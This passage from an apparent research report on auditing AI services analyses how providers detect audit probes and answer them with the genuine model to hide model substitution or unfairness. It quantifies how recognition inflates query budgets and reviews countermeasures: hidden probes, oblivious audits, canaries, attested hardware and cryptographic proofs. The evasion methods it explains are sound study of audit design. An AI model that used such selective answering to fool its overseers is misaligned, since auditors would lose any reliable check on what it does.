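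Some of the clearest signals linked accounts to each other. Business Standard's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, MiniMax of data copying, distillation attacks* reports that Anthropic observed synchronised traffic, identical usage patterns and shared payment methods in the DeepSeek campaign. An auditor who spreads checks over ten accounts but pays for them all with one card and runs the checks on one schedule may gain little, because a provider that notices one account could find the other nine.

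Mixing suspicious traffic with ordinary requests does not guarantee concealment either. The Hacker News reports that Anthropic found a proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Outsiders cannot calculate a recognition rate from such cases, because the published counts include only the campaigns Anthropic found.

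The smallest of the three campaigns, DeepSeek's, involved over 150,000 exchanges, slightly more than the 131,400 calls that B3IT makes in a year of hourly checks. But the one-token replies that B3IT collects would be useless for training a competing model. It is unclear from the published descriptions whether a system that looks for distillation would ignore such traffic or flag it as abnormal.

OpenAI has since reported, in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 30, 2026), that it stopped an operation to extract its models' hidden reasoning, the internal working that users do not see. The earliest activity it observed was in the first week of July, nearly three months before the announcement, although OpenAI may have noticed it well before publishing.

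Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 12, 2026) cites early evidence that new methods have cut the amount of data distillers collect by around 90% to 99%. This is the company's own estimate, and it measures the data distillers obtained, which a developer can reduce without recognising the same share of their requests.

### No documented case of a recognised audit

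These statements show that large developers examine prompts, connect accounts and act on what they find. A developer could presumably use the same systems to look for audits. However, none of the studies and company statements discussed here documents a provider noticing an audit of model identity in practice or measures how often this happens. Such cases may exist, and a provider that answered audits selectively would have reason to conceal it. Researchers obtained the recognition rates of 99.6% and above in experiments where they played the provider and knew which queries were audits.

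The evidence about monitoring also comes from developers, while much of the evidence of possible substitution concerns relays. A relay's operator may have a stronger motive than the developer to recognise audits. But a small relay may lack the staff or data to build a system to recognise them, and none of these sources shows that any relay has tried.

In a letter to a US congressional committee dated February 12, 2026, OpenAI said that Chinese companies use third-party routers and unauthorised resellers to get around its access restrictions (quoted in Computer Weekly, *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*). Relays are therefore among the customers that developers have most reason to watch. If a developer shut down a relay's accounts, the relay might have to change its source overnight, and the auditor would see only that the endpoint's behavior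 had changed.

An auditor may also attract a developer's attention, especially during enrollment. A system that looks for extraction could mistake 5,000 calls with only five different prompts, or hundreds of questions about obscure facts, for the start of a distillation campaign.

A developer that mistook an auditor for a distiller might alter the replies it sends, which could be worse than blocking the account. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, describes distillers who test the quality of the replies they receive to detect defensive countermeasures. This suggests that some defenses change the replies instead of refusing the request. Altered replies would make the auditor's reference wrong, and honest relays could then fail the audit.

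## What recognition does to the evidence

A provider that recognises a probe can send it to the genuine model and return that model's reply. The reply then matches the reference, and the auditor learns nothing from it about what ordinary customers receive. The auditor can detect a substitute model only through probes that the provider fails to recognise.

Cai and colleagues note that the provider can also return a stored reply instead of querying the genuine model each time. Log probabilities offer no protection here, because the provider can take them from the genuine model too. A provider that is unsure can divert fewer requests whenever a pattern of queries looks like an audit.

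### How many queries still count

Let d be the share of probes that the provider recognises, and let s be the probability that an unrecognised probe returns a changed answer, meaning one that the genuine model would not have given. If recognition is unrelated to whether a probe would have exposed the substitute, each query returns a changed answer with probability (1 − d)s. After n queries, the auditor can expect n(1 − d)s changed answers, so collecting m of them takes on average

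n = m / ((1 − d)s)

An auditor needs twice as many queries if the provider recognises half of the probes, and 100 times as many if it recognises 99%. A 95% chance of getting at least ten changed answers requires about one and a half times as many queries as getting ten on average.

The number of queries needed rises faster if the auditor must detect a small shift in an average. When a provider substitutes another model on every request but recognises 90% of the probes, 10% of the audit's replies come from the substitute. The auditor sees the same mix of replies as from a provider that recognises nothing and diverts 10% of requests. The budgets for partial substitution therefore apply, with ε replaced by ε(1 − d). The table uses s = 0.3 for the changed answers and, for the average, the earlier example of a model that picks 3 or 7.

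| Probes recognised (d) | Average number of queries for ten changed answers | Calls to detect full substitution from the share of 3s |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33 | 7 |
| 60% | 83 | 38 |
| 80% | 167 | 140 |
| 90% | 333 | 530 |
| 95% | 667 | 2,030 |
| 99% | 3,333 | 48,600 |
| 100% | no number suffices | no number suffices |

When d = 1, the formula's denominator is zero. Every reply comes from the genuine model, so the auditor flags the endpoint at the same rate as an honest one, however many calls the audit makes.

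Recognition also distorts the estimate of the share of requests the provider diverts. With d = 90%, an auditor would estimate that the provider diverts about a tenth of its traffic, even though every customer receives the substitute. Sending more queries would reduce the random error in this estimate but not its bias.

A provider that recognises accounts rather than individual prompts may answer an audit's first calls with the substitute and later ones with the genuine model. Suppose it recognises the auditor's account after 20 of 250 calls. In the example with 3 and 7, the first 20 replies alone would expose the substitute almost every time. A test that uses only the total number of 3s in all 250 replies would detect it little more than half the time, because the 230 genuine replies dilute the evidence.

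A provider could also train a substitute to resemble the genuine model on a small set of known probes, and the substitute might then pass without any selective answering.

### What filtering cost in tests on image classifiers

The formula assumes that the provider recognises useful and useless probes equally often. Hoque and colleagues showed that sensitive probes are easier to recognise. They also measured how many queries an auditor needs when a provider filters them out.

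They used the same five probing methods on nine combinations of image model and dataset. Each combination had 30 altered models, five for each of six kinds of modification, such as fine-tuning, pruning and reduced numerical precision. For each method, they ran 500 probes through every altered model, which gave 135,000 pairs of probe and model. In the main test, the provider knew which method the auditor used and answered every recognised probe with the original model's label.

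Hoque and colleagues then calculated how many queries would give the auditor a 95% chance of seeing at least ten changed labels. In the table, the budgets without filtering are approximate and come from applying the same calculation to their unfiltered rates.

| Probes | Labels changed, no filter | Labels changed, with filter | Queries needed, no filter | Queries needed, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
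| SDBF | 49.4% | none observed | 30 | at least 708,000 |
| IBSF | 45.8% | 0.016% | 30 | 96,400 |
| PublicCheck | 29.4% | 0.38% | 50 | 4,082 |
| MiSentry | 20.8% | 0.61% | 70 | 2,589 |
| SSF | 13.0% | 0.010% | 120 | 151,400 |
| Ordinary images | 7.1% | 7.0% | 220 | 221 |

Without a filter, all five methods need fewer queries than ordinary images, which is the reason for using them. With the filter, the four methods that still produced changed labels need between 2,589 and 151,400 queries, at least eleven times as many as ordinary images. For SDBF, no changed label got past the filter in any of the 135,000 pairs, so Hoque and colleagues can give only a lower bound on the queries it needs. The filter hardly affects ordinary images because it wrongly flags only about 1.2% of them.

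The choice of ten changed labels barely affects the comparison. An auditor who needed only one would need about 490 MiSentry probes or 42 ordinary images, nearly the same ratio as for ten.

For the four methods with a measurable rate, the filter lowered that rate by more than the formula predicts. It recognised 99.89% of the IBSF probes, which should have left 0.050% of queries returning a changed label, but the measured rate was a third of that. The few probes it missed were less sensitive than average. An auditor who knows d and uses the formula may therefore set too small a budget.

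Probes kept their advantage in one case, where the provider had trained its filter on one method, MiSentry, and the auditor used another, PublicCheck. The filter caught only about a quarter of the probes, and 66 queries were enough. Hoque and colleagues chose this case because it was the worst for the provider, and they note that a better filter might reduce the advantage.

The figure of 221 for ordinary images is an average over very different modifications. Reduced precision changed the labels of 21% of ordinary images, so about 70 queries would be enough to detect it. Fine-tuning the last layer changed only 0.24% of labels, so detecting it would take about 6,500 queries. Ordinary inputs are hard to filter out, but an auditor who uses them may need a large budget to detect a slight change.

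### Which substitutes escape when only some probes are recognised

Lu and colleagues studied the same problem for a language model. A CertClaim auditor records how a coding agent works on its tasks and also sends separate probes. Each probe is a single request without the tools that coding software normally includes, which could help a provider recognise it.

To simulate this, Lu and colleagues took stored audits of ten substitutes for Qwen3.5-27B. They replaced a growing share of the substitutes' probe replies with replies from the genuine model, but left the coding sessions unchanged. The table shows how often the audit still detected each substitute.

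| Substitute | 0% recognised | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit version of the genuine model | 100% | 75% | 15% | 5% | 2% | 5% |
| Edited version that behaves almost the same | 100% | 72% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Version with refusals removed | 100% | 100% | 100% | 85% | 32% | 25% |
| Each of the other seven | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The seven substitutes that the audit always caught include two smaller Qwen3.5 models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and two versions of the genuine model with further training. Most of the seven work so differently on coding tasks that the audit can detect them from the sessions alone. The 4-bit version and the edited version are almost indistinguishable from the genuine model in the sessions, so the audit needs the probes to detect them.

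Lu and colleagues conclude that these two escape detection only if the provider recognises most of the probes. But recognising half seems to be enough, since in their results detection had already fallen to 15% and 10% at that level. The 4-bit version is also the one a provider would have a clear financial reason to use, because it needs less memory.

More coding tasks can replace the lost evidence for some substitutes. The simulation used one batch of three tasks per audit, with two versions of each task. With four batches, the sessions alone detected the version with refusals removed in every audit, up from 22.5% with one batch. They still detected the 4-bit and edited versions in at most 17.5% of audits.

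The sessions alone detected Qwen3.6-27B, the successor of the advertised model, in only 52% of audits, but the full audit detected it every time, even when the genuine model answered all the probes. This is probably because CertClaim accepts an endpoint only if a single permitted configuration explains all the evidence. The genuine replies came from the default configuration, so they ruled out other configurations that might have explained the sessions. A provider that answers selectively may therefore also have to match the configuration it uses elsewhere.

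The simulation covers one advertised model and assumes that the provider never recognises the coding sessions. In the earlier test, a classifier recognised nearly all of the synthetic tasks. If the provider recognised the coding sessions as well, it could answer the whole audit with the genuine model, and the audit would detect none of the ten substitutes.

### Fairness audits and the limits of a single source

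A provider can cheat in a fairness audit by changing its answers, whereas cheating in an identity audit usually requires access to the genuine model. Suppose a regulator asks a lender's system about 400 loan applicants and compares the approval rates of two groups. The difference is the demographic parity gap, and the lender passes if the gap is no larger than a set tolerance. A lender that recognises the audit can engage in what researchers call fairwashing, approving a few more applicants from one group while leaving the system unchanged for everyone outside the audit.

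Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, a later revision of a 2023 paper, prove that an auditor cannot detect this if the audit interface is the only source of information. Their argument assumes that the platform knows the questions and the criterion. There are then two possibilities:

1. No set of answers to these questions would satisfy the criterion. Every platform fails, including fair ones, and the audit is useless.
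2. Some set of answers would satisfy it. An unfair platform can return exactly those answers, and a fair platform could have returned the same ones.

In the second case, the auditor has the same data whether the platform is fair or not, so any rule that flags the unfair platform must also flag a fair one that gives the same answers. Asking more questions does not help, because the platform can choose suitable answers to those too. Clumsy manipulation can still fail, but only because the altered answers do not meet the criterion.

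The argument no longer holds if the auditor can check the platform's answers against a second source that the platform does not control, such as decisions collected from the public service. In a test on census data, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues detected manipulation 70% of the time by cross-checking 127 of 750 queries, even though the auditor had to infer each person's gender from their name, with 94.2% accuracy. The auditor has to measure this accuracy with independent data. If the platform supplied the figure, it could overstate the expected number of errors and pass off its manipulation as ordinary mismatches.

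### Two changed answers out of 400

Very few altered answers may be enough to pass. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, show that the number of answers a platform has to change is at least

(true gap − tolerance) × size of the smaller group, rounded up

With 400 applicants split evenly, each group has 200. Changing the answer for one applicant moves their group's approval rate by 1/200, or 0.005, so two changes hide an excess of 0.01.

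An excess this small would be hard to establish even with honest answers. If approval rates are near 50%, the gap has a standard error of about 0.05 in a sample of 400. A regulator would have more reason to worry about an excess of 0.10. Hiding it takes 20 changed answers, only 5% of the total. If the smaller group has 40 of the 400 applicants, four changes are enough to hide it. Doubling the size of the audit doubles the number of changes required, but the share stays the same.

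Godinot and colleagues also cite a case involving Meta's Ad Library, which lets outsiders search for advertisements by keyword. According to a 2025 Reuters report, Meta monitored the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for fraudulent ads. It then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads they found in Japan, which made the platform appear to have fewer fraudulent ads than it did. The case suggests that a company may act on what it learns about a regulator's queries, although it did not involve an audit of a model. Godinot and colleagues propose an "oblivious" audit, in which the platform cannot tell which of its answers the auditor will read.

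### Why choosing the questions more carefully may not help

*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) examines whether an auditor can limit manipulation by choosing each question based on the previous answers. It considers a platform that answers honestly during the audit and changes its model afterwards. The new model must give the same answers to the audited questions, because the auditor could ask them again.

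How far the platform can change depends on its model's capacity, meaning how many different patterns of answers the model can fit. Suppose the model can fit any pattern, and the auditor has asked about 10% of each of two groups. After the audit, the platform could approve everyone else in the first group and reject everyone else in the second, or do the reverse. Between these two extremes, the demographic parity gap differs by 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, when the largest conceivable difference is 2. In general, this difference is

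2 − (share of first group audited + share of second group audited)

The formula depends only on how many people are audited in each group, not on which people the auditor picks or what the platform answers, so no strategy can beat random sampling. To limit the possible change to 0.1, the auditor would have to query the platform about 95% of the people in each group.

Real models cannot fit every pattern on all possible inputs, so Godinot and colleagues extend the argument to models that can fit any answers to a limited set of questions and remain accurate elsewhere. They tested four kinds of model on three datasets, auditing 10% of each. Manipulation was generally easier with higher-capacity models, and on two datasets the possible change in the gap was close to the maximum of 2. Simple linear models allowed little manipulation on the larger datasets.

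The study covers yes-or-no decisions and does not test language models, but the same concern applies to an identity audit that repeats fixed probes. Consistent answers to those probes do not show how the provider handles other requests, especially if it can choose a model for each one.

### Using answers the platform does not know

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) starts from the worst case, in which the platform sees all the audit questions at once and recognises every one. The auditor can compare the platform's answers with a private set of examples whose correct answers the auditor already knows.

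The auditor now checks whether the answers are fair and whether they are about as accurate as a good model's should be. A platform that changes answers to close the gap between groups will often get some of them wrong. If its error rate exceeds a threshold, the auditor flags the platform as manipulative.

The auditor has to keep the correct answers secret, so a public benchmark is a poor basis for this check. The paper proves that a platform that knows the correct answers and the threshold can always escape detection by giving answers that are both fair and accurate enough. It assumes that such answers exist, since otherwise the auditor would know in advance that no platform could pass.

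Secrecy alone is not enough either. In the paper's theoretical model, the auditor has no chance of detecting the manipulation if the correct answers show no gap between the groups, because moving a biased model's answers towards equality then does not take them further from the correct ones.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested the method on photographs of celebrities and on US census records. They simulated the platform with four existing techniques for making models fairer, applied only to the answers the auditor would see. The platform could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points.

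They then varied the audit budget from 100 to 5,000 examples in four cases. The amount of unfairness the platform could hide fell to zero in only one case, recognising whether a person was smiling. This is an easy task on which good models have similar accuracy, so the auditor can set a strict threshold. In the other three cases, honest models vary more, and the platform could hide some unfairness within that variation at every budget.

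Keeping the reference answers private helps even less when a provider answers selectively in an identity audit. A lender that conceals unfairness has to alter some decisions, and the altered decisions may be wrong, which private answers could reveal. A provider that recognises an identity probe returns the genuine model's reply, which matches any accurate reference, even if the auditor has kept it secret.

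## Audit designs that allow for recognition

An auditor can make an audit harder to recognise by using inconspicuous probes and keeping them secret. But inconspicuous probes tend to reveal less, so the audit needs more of them, and other people cannot easily check a result that depends on secret probes. If the provider agrees to take part, or a regulator requires it to, the auditor can also use designs in which the provider gains little by recognising the audit.

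### Ordinary inputs

The hardest probes to filter out are requests that customers might have sent anyway. In the tests on image classifiers, an audit with ordinary images took 221 queries against a provider that filtered probes, while the most sensitive probes would have needed about 30 without a filter. If the provider recognises a share d of the probes, that second number grows by a factor of 1/(1 − d), and the two designs cost the same when

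30 / (1 − d) = 221, and so d ≈ 86%

An auditor who expects the provider to recognise fewer probes than this would save queries by using the special probes. The true break-even point is probably lower, because some filters in those tests let through mainly the less sensitive probes.

Auditing a language model with ordinary inputs takes fewer queries if the auditor has the weights. The rank-based uniformity test then needs only 100 real user prompts. An auditor without the weights has to use a test such as Model Equality Testing, which takes more queries and often flags honest endpoints whose settings differ from the reference's. Choosing natural text to escape recognition may therefore lead such an auditor to wrongly accuse more providers.

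A company that is a customer of an open-weight model could avoid audit calls. Because the rank-based test and *API-TAIL* score replies with a local copy of the model, the company could draw 100 or 200 replies at random from its own logs and score those. The provider would have answered them before anyone chose them for the audit, so it could not have recognised them as audit queries. The company would use computing time instead of queries, and it would have to recalibrate the test for its own prompts and settings. It might also be unable to publish the evidence, since real prompts often contain confidential text.

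### Fresh questions in other forms

A standard request in KBF, the method based on obscure facts, has several features that a provider could look for. It opens with a fixed instruction, then lists up to ten fill-in-the-blank sentences on one subject, all with numerical answers. Fang and colleagues tested four other formats, each without some of these features.

| Format | What the auditor sends | Questions per request |
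|---|---|---|
| Entity cloze | Sentences with a blank for a name, such as the author of a little-known book | Up to ten |
| Numerical question | Direct questions with numerical answers | Up to ten |
| Natural batch | Reworded questions after a casual opening, with no instructions on format | Ten |
| Single question | One reworded question and nothing else | One |

For the last two formats, a cheap model, GPT-4.1-mini, rewords the questions, checks that their meaning has not changed, and later extracts the numbers from the free-text replies. Fang and colleagues ran a separate enrollment for each format on five models. With each format, the audit caught all ten substitutions they tried and raised no false alarms in five honest trials.

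The samples are small. Five honest trials without an alarm are compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 45%, and ten detections in ten trials are compatible with a power as low as 74%. The trials do suggest that KBF works without its usual wording, but they measured detection of substitutes, not how easily a provider could recognise each format.

The single-question format looks most like ordinary use but takes the most calls. The 224 questions for Claude Sonnet 4.6 fit into fewer than 40 batched requests. Asking them one at a time would take 224 requests, plus another 224 calls to GPT-4.1-mini to read the replies. The extra requests give the auditor more independent chances to reach a substitute model that answers only some requests.

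An auditor can also replace the questions regularly. At the prices Fang and colleagues report for Claude Opus 4.6, a year of daily checks costs about $90 with one set of questions, $112 with a new set every month, and $840 with a new set every day. With daily replacement, a relay would receive each question only once.

A provider that keeps a list of old questions won't recognise new ones, but a provider that has learned the style might. The classifier that Lu and colleagues trained on coding audits also recognised tasks from templates it had never seen. Fang and colleagues have published their scripts, so for about $2 a relay could enroll the same model and use the resulting questions as training examples. They assume that the relay may know the method and any public questions, and say that KBF offers no cryptographic security against perfect recognition.

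Secret questions also make an audit harder to reproduce, because nobody else can repeat a check without them. An auditor who renews the questions regularly could publish each retired set with the replies. Others could then check the calculation and, if the genuine model had not changed, test the reference answers again.

### One public set and one private set

Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, propose using public and private probes side by side. They are concerned with whether people can later tell which system a safety claim was about. For example, a regulator may certify a model in March and want to know in June whether the service offered under that name still runs the same model.

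In this scheme, the auditor publishes part of the probe set so that anyone can repeat the check, and keeps the rest private and replaces it over time. A provider that has adapted to the public probes will still give the expected answers to them, but its answers to the private probes will change. A disagreement between the two results is therefore evidence of adaptation.

KBF has 224 questions for Claude Sonnet 4.6. If an auditor splits them evenly, the threshold for a flag on the private half alone is 10 mismatches out of 112 (8.9%), compared with 16 out of 224 (7.1%) for the whole set. To keep the original threshold, the auditor would have to enroll another 224 questions and send twice as many at every check.

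The gap between the halves also allows a rough estimate of d, the share of public probes that the provider recognises:

d ≈ 1 − (public mismatch rate − e) / (private mismatch rate − e)

where e is the genuine model's own mismatch rate. If e is 1.3%, and the suspect contradicts 3.2% of the public answers and 20% of the private ones, d is about 90%. The estimate assumes that both halves are equally sensitive to the substitute and that the provider recognises none of the private probes.

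That last assumption weakens as the auditor uses the probes, because the provider receives each private probe the first time the auditor sends it. Ristea and Mavroudis hold that no set of probes can defeat a provider that has optimised its service against them, and they do not claim that rotation solves the problem. They recommend fingerprinting mainly for detecting changes that nobody is trying to hide.

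### Spreading the calls over accounts

Ristea and Mavroudis also call on auditors to vary their locations, internet addresses, access tokens, accounts and patterns of use so that the audit blends in with normal traffic.

Variation of this kind makes the results harder to interpret, because a provider may legitimately serve different configurations to different regions or account types, or test a new version on some users. An auditor who changes accounts between checks may mistake such a difference for a change over time.

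To measure how stable OpenAI's services were, Ristea and Mavroudis sent one fixed prompt 69,600 times over two months in spring 2026. They used one account and one address, the opposite of what they recommend for covert audits, and recorded the code that OpenAI returns to identify its server configuration. Each of the six model names returned between 37 and 223 different codes, and no code accounted for more than 18.8% of a model's replies. Because everything on their side stayed the same, they could attribute the variation to OpenAI. An auditor who needs both concealment and a clean comparison would have to run a full series of queries from each account, which multiplies the total.

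Providers have good reasons to look for the traffic patterns that Ristea and Mavroudis recommend, because distillation, fraud and attempts to evade a ban can all look like a covert audit.

If the provider suspends the accounts, the auditor loses the series of checks and perhaps access to the reference. The contract may also permit the suspension, because terms of use can restrict how many accounts a customer opens, what a customer may automate, and whether a customer may publish benchmark results. These terms differ between providers and change over time, so an auditor has to read the current version before planning the audit.

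An auditor can reduce this conflict by hiding the audit only from the party under suspicion. When the suspect is a relay, the developer has no part in the suspected substitution, so the auditor can tell the developer about the enrollment calls and ask for permission. Only the calls to the relay have to look ordinary. Real customers can also pool results from their own accounts. If fifty customers each send five requests, they can complete a 250-call audit without false identities, although they would have to agree on the settings and trust one another's records.

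A safe harbour would address the legal risk. The provider promises not to suspend or sue people who test its service in good faith and follow certain rules, such as limits on volume and on the use of the replies. But the provider usually needs to know whom the promise covers. If auditors register their accounts in advance, the provider can recognise every call they make, which is a problem for an identity audit. Letting auditors identify themselves after the audit, or register with a regulator that keeps the list secret, would avoid this. The provider's automated systems might still block an account before the auditor comes forward.

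### The oblivious audit

Godinot and colleagues do not try to hide the audit. In their design, the provider knows that an audit is under way and sees every question that might matter, but cannot tell which answers the auditor reads. They assume a regulator with the power to require this. For an audit of loan decisions, it would work as follows:

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large candidate set, such as 2,000 applicants.
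2. The provider runs its model on all 2,000 and stores the decisions in a table. It sends the auditor a digest, a short code calculated from the table, which commits the provider to these decisions without revealing them.
3. The auditor chooses 400 applicants at random. To read a decision, the auditor sends an encrypted list with a 1 for the column of the table that contains it and a 0 for every other column.
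4. The provider multiplies the table by the encrypted list, which it can do without decrypting it, and returns the encrypted result. Only the auditor can decrypt this. Cryptographers call the technique private information retrieval.
5. The auditor verifies a proof that the replies came from the committed table, so the provider cannot change its decisions during the audit.
6. The auditor calculates the gap between the groups' approval rates and compares some of the decisions with answers from another source.

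The auditor still reads only 400 decisions, so the provider reveals no more about its model than in an ordinary audit of that size. Each retrieval query takes about a millisecond and 8 KiB of data with a 128 KiB table, which is far larger than 2,000 yes-or-no decisions need. The main burden is that the provider has to process five times as many applicants.

The encryption hides the auditor's choice, but the provider could still have put false decisions in the table. The auditor therefore needs canaries, applicants for whom the auditor already knows the decision that the provider's model really makes. If the provider has altered m of n answers and the auditor checks k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one altered answer is

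1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n.

In the ordinary audit of 400 applicants, changing two answers was enough to hide an excess gap of 0.01. With 40 canaries, the chance that neither altered answer is among them is (360 × 359)/(400 × 399), or 81%, so the auditor catches the provider 19% of the time. With 200 canaries, the chance of detection is 75%. To reach 95%, the auditor would need to know 311 of the 400 decisions in advance. Godinot and colleagues use a simpler formula, 1 − (1 − m/n)^k, where m of the n answers are altered and k are checked. It gives 18% for 40 canaries and 63% for 200. The formula is too low for large k because it treats the checks as independent, which allows the auditor to check the same answer twice.

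Larger lies are much easier to catch. To hide an excess of 0.10, a provider would have to alter 20 answers, and 40 canaries would expose at least one of those 88% of the time.

Godinot and colleagues suggest that the auditor could get the canaries' answers from crowd workers or from the provider's public service. Crowd workers can give the right decisions, but even an unmanipulated model makes mistakes. The models in the paper's credit experiments were right about 82% of the time, so such a model would disagree with about 7 of 40 correct labels. The public service gives the model's actual decisions, but only if the provider does not recognise the canary queries there. The auditor therefore still has to avoid recognition, but for 40 ordinary-looking queries instead of 400 declared ones.

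Hiding the selection helps because the provider has to allow for chance. Godinot and colleagues calculate that the following number of changes is enough to pass with probability 1 − δ:

(true gap − tolerance + √(2 ln(4/δ) / n_min)) × N_min

Here n_min is the size of the smaller group among the answers the auditor reads, and N_min is its size in the whole candidate set. Suppose the tolerance is 0.05, the true gap is 0.15, and both groups are equally large. For a 95% chance of passing, the square root is 0.21, which exceeds the tolerance, so the provider cannot build in that large a safety margin. The most it can do is hide the whole gap by changing 150 of the 2,000 decisions, or 7.5%. In an ordinary audit it would change 20 of 400, or 5%. With 40 canaries, the chance of detection is therefore about 96%, up from 88% in the ordinary audit.

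A provider that accepted an even chance of failing could change only 100 of the 2,000 decisions, again 5%, and the canaries would expose it about as often as in an ordinary audit. The share stays at 5% with a larger candidate set. The benefit of the design therefore depends on how sure of passing the provider wants to be.

The same reasoning applies to the published experiments, in which a simulated provider tried to hide half of its unfairness. With 50 canaries, the oblivious design raised the chance of detection from 68% to 90% for race in COMPAS, a dataset on criminal reoffending, and from 1.5% to 2.8% for language in a set of social media posts, where the smaller group made up 8% of the data. In all seven test cases, the reported sizes imply that the provider hid the entire gap in the oblivious audit but half of it in the ordinary one, an assumption that alone doubles the share of altered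 answers.

In an identity audit, hiding the selection would add little, because the provider could answer the entire candidate set with the genuine model. The canaries would still be useful, since they let the auditor compare the replies it receives with those ordinary customers receive. But a language model's replies vary, so one mismatch would prove nothing, and the auditor would again need one of the statistical tests.

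### Trusted hardware

If the provider cooperates, it can supply evidence about the model directly. For example, it can run the model in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that keeps the rest of the machine from reading or altering what runs inside it. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a page by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, notes that modern processors and some AI chips already have the necessary features.

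In the design Ristea and Mavroudis describe, the provider commits to the weights and the serving configuration when the system starts. The hardware then issues an attestation report, which ties a signing key to exactly that software and hardware, and the system signs every reply with the key. A customer can check the signature without seeing the weights. Any change to the configuration produces a different report, even if the new model answers every known probe exactly as the old one did.

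With valid signatures, an identity audit would need neither reference queries nor verification queries. If a provider substituted another model for only some replies, the customer could identify those replies because they would lack the right signature. The customer would still have to learn from a trustworthy source which report belongs to the advertised model. A relay that forwards requests to a developer's API has no model of its own to attest, so the developer would have to sign the replies and the relay would have to pass the signatures on.

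The guarantee depends on the hardware and on whoever sets it up. Ristea and Mavroudis warn that it fails if the provider controls the attestation system from end to end. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, NVIDIA's documentation for its H100 chip excludes sophisticated physical attacks from the protection. This matters because the provider under audit usually has physical access to the machines, or rents them from someone who does. Ristea and Mavroudis regard deployment as the main obstacle, since commercial services would need suitable hardware, considerable engineering, and a key-management system, which does not yet exist for AI.

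### FlashProve: a mathematical proof for each reply

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the hardware. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2, 2026) presents a prototype called FlashProve and gives secret substitution by a routing service as one reason for the work. FlashProve uses a zkSNARK, a short proof that a calculation was done correctly, which reveals none of the secret numbers used in the calculation.

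The provider publishes a commitment, a mathematical fingerprint of the model's weights. For each reply, it calculates a proof that the committed weights produced that reply from the prompt. Anyone with the commitment, prompt, reply and proof can check the proof on an ordinary processor. Because the check requires the prompt, a host that adds hidden instructions would presumably have to disclose them.

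The team tested the system on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives the costs:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Preparing the model | 39 minutes, once per roughly 16 million requests |
| Commitment that the customer downloads | 6.5 MB |
| Proof for a request of 1,024 tokens | 18.78 MB |
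| Producing proofs on one H100 chip | About 110 tokens per second |
| Checking one proof | 17 seconds with 24 processor threads, 21 seconds with one |

A proof for a full request thus occupies the chip for about nine seconds. Anthropic says proofs take roughly 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as vLLM, a widely used program for running models, needs to process the same prompts. An earlier system, VerInf, was much slower. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model.

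With this much overhead, a provider is unlikely to prove every reply. If it supplied proofs only on request, and customers had to ask in advance, the request would reveal the audit. The auditor could instead ask for proofs of replies already delivered. If the provider had used a substitute, it could not change those replies or produce valid proofs for them. If it had diverted 10% of requests, 29 randomly chosen replies would have a 95% chance of including at least one from a diverted request. The earlier method of counting telltale replies needed 38 calls and about 2,280 reference replies for the same chance of detection. Proving one reply in a thousand would add 7% to 9.5% to the GPU time for processing prompts.

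Such a scheme would not yet work on ordinary services. According to Infobae, Anthropic acknowledges that the prototype handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, works only for mixture-of-experts models (which use a fraction of their parameters for each token), and covers a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers and always picks the most probable token. Commercial services normally use floating-point arithmetic and some randomness.

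The difference in arithmetic is enough to make genuine replies fail. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports a test on 192 replies that the model had generated conventionally. None matched the whole-number version's first choice at every token. FlashProve also has a looser rule that tolerates some deviation, but passing it does not establish how the provider generated the text. If the limits were generous, a model closely related to the advertised one might also pass.

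A proof also depends on the commitment it refers to. Ticong notes that customers need to get the commitment from a trusted party, because a provider that supplied its own could commit to the cheaper model. The proof covers only the tokens selected for checking. The main benchmark checked one generated token per request, although Anthropic found no measurable slowdown when it checked all of them.

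The software itself requires some trust. The team verified the protocol and a slow reference program in Lean, a system for checking mathematical proofs by computer. The fast program meant for everyday use has not been verified this way, though it gave the same verdict as the reference program on every test proof. Anthropic describes FlashProve as a research prototype and has announced no plans to build it into its commercial Claude services.

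If a service ran in a form that FlashProve can prove, auditors would not need the reference, the probes or the repeated identity checks for the replies that the proofs cover. An independent evaluator could also confirm that customers receive the model the evaluator tested. Auditors would still need queries to find out whether that model is accurate, safe or fair.
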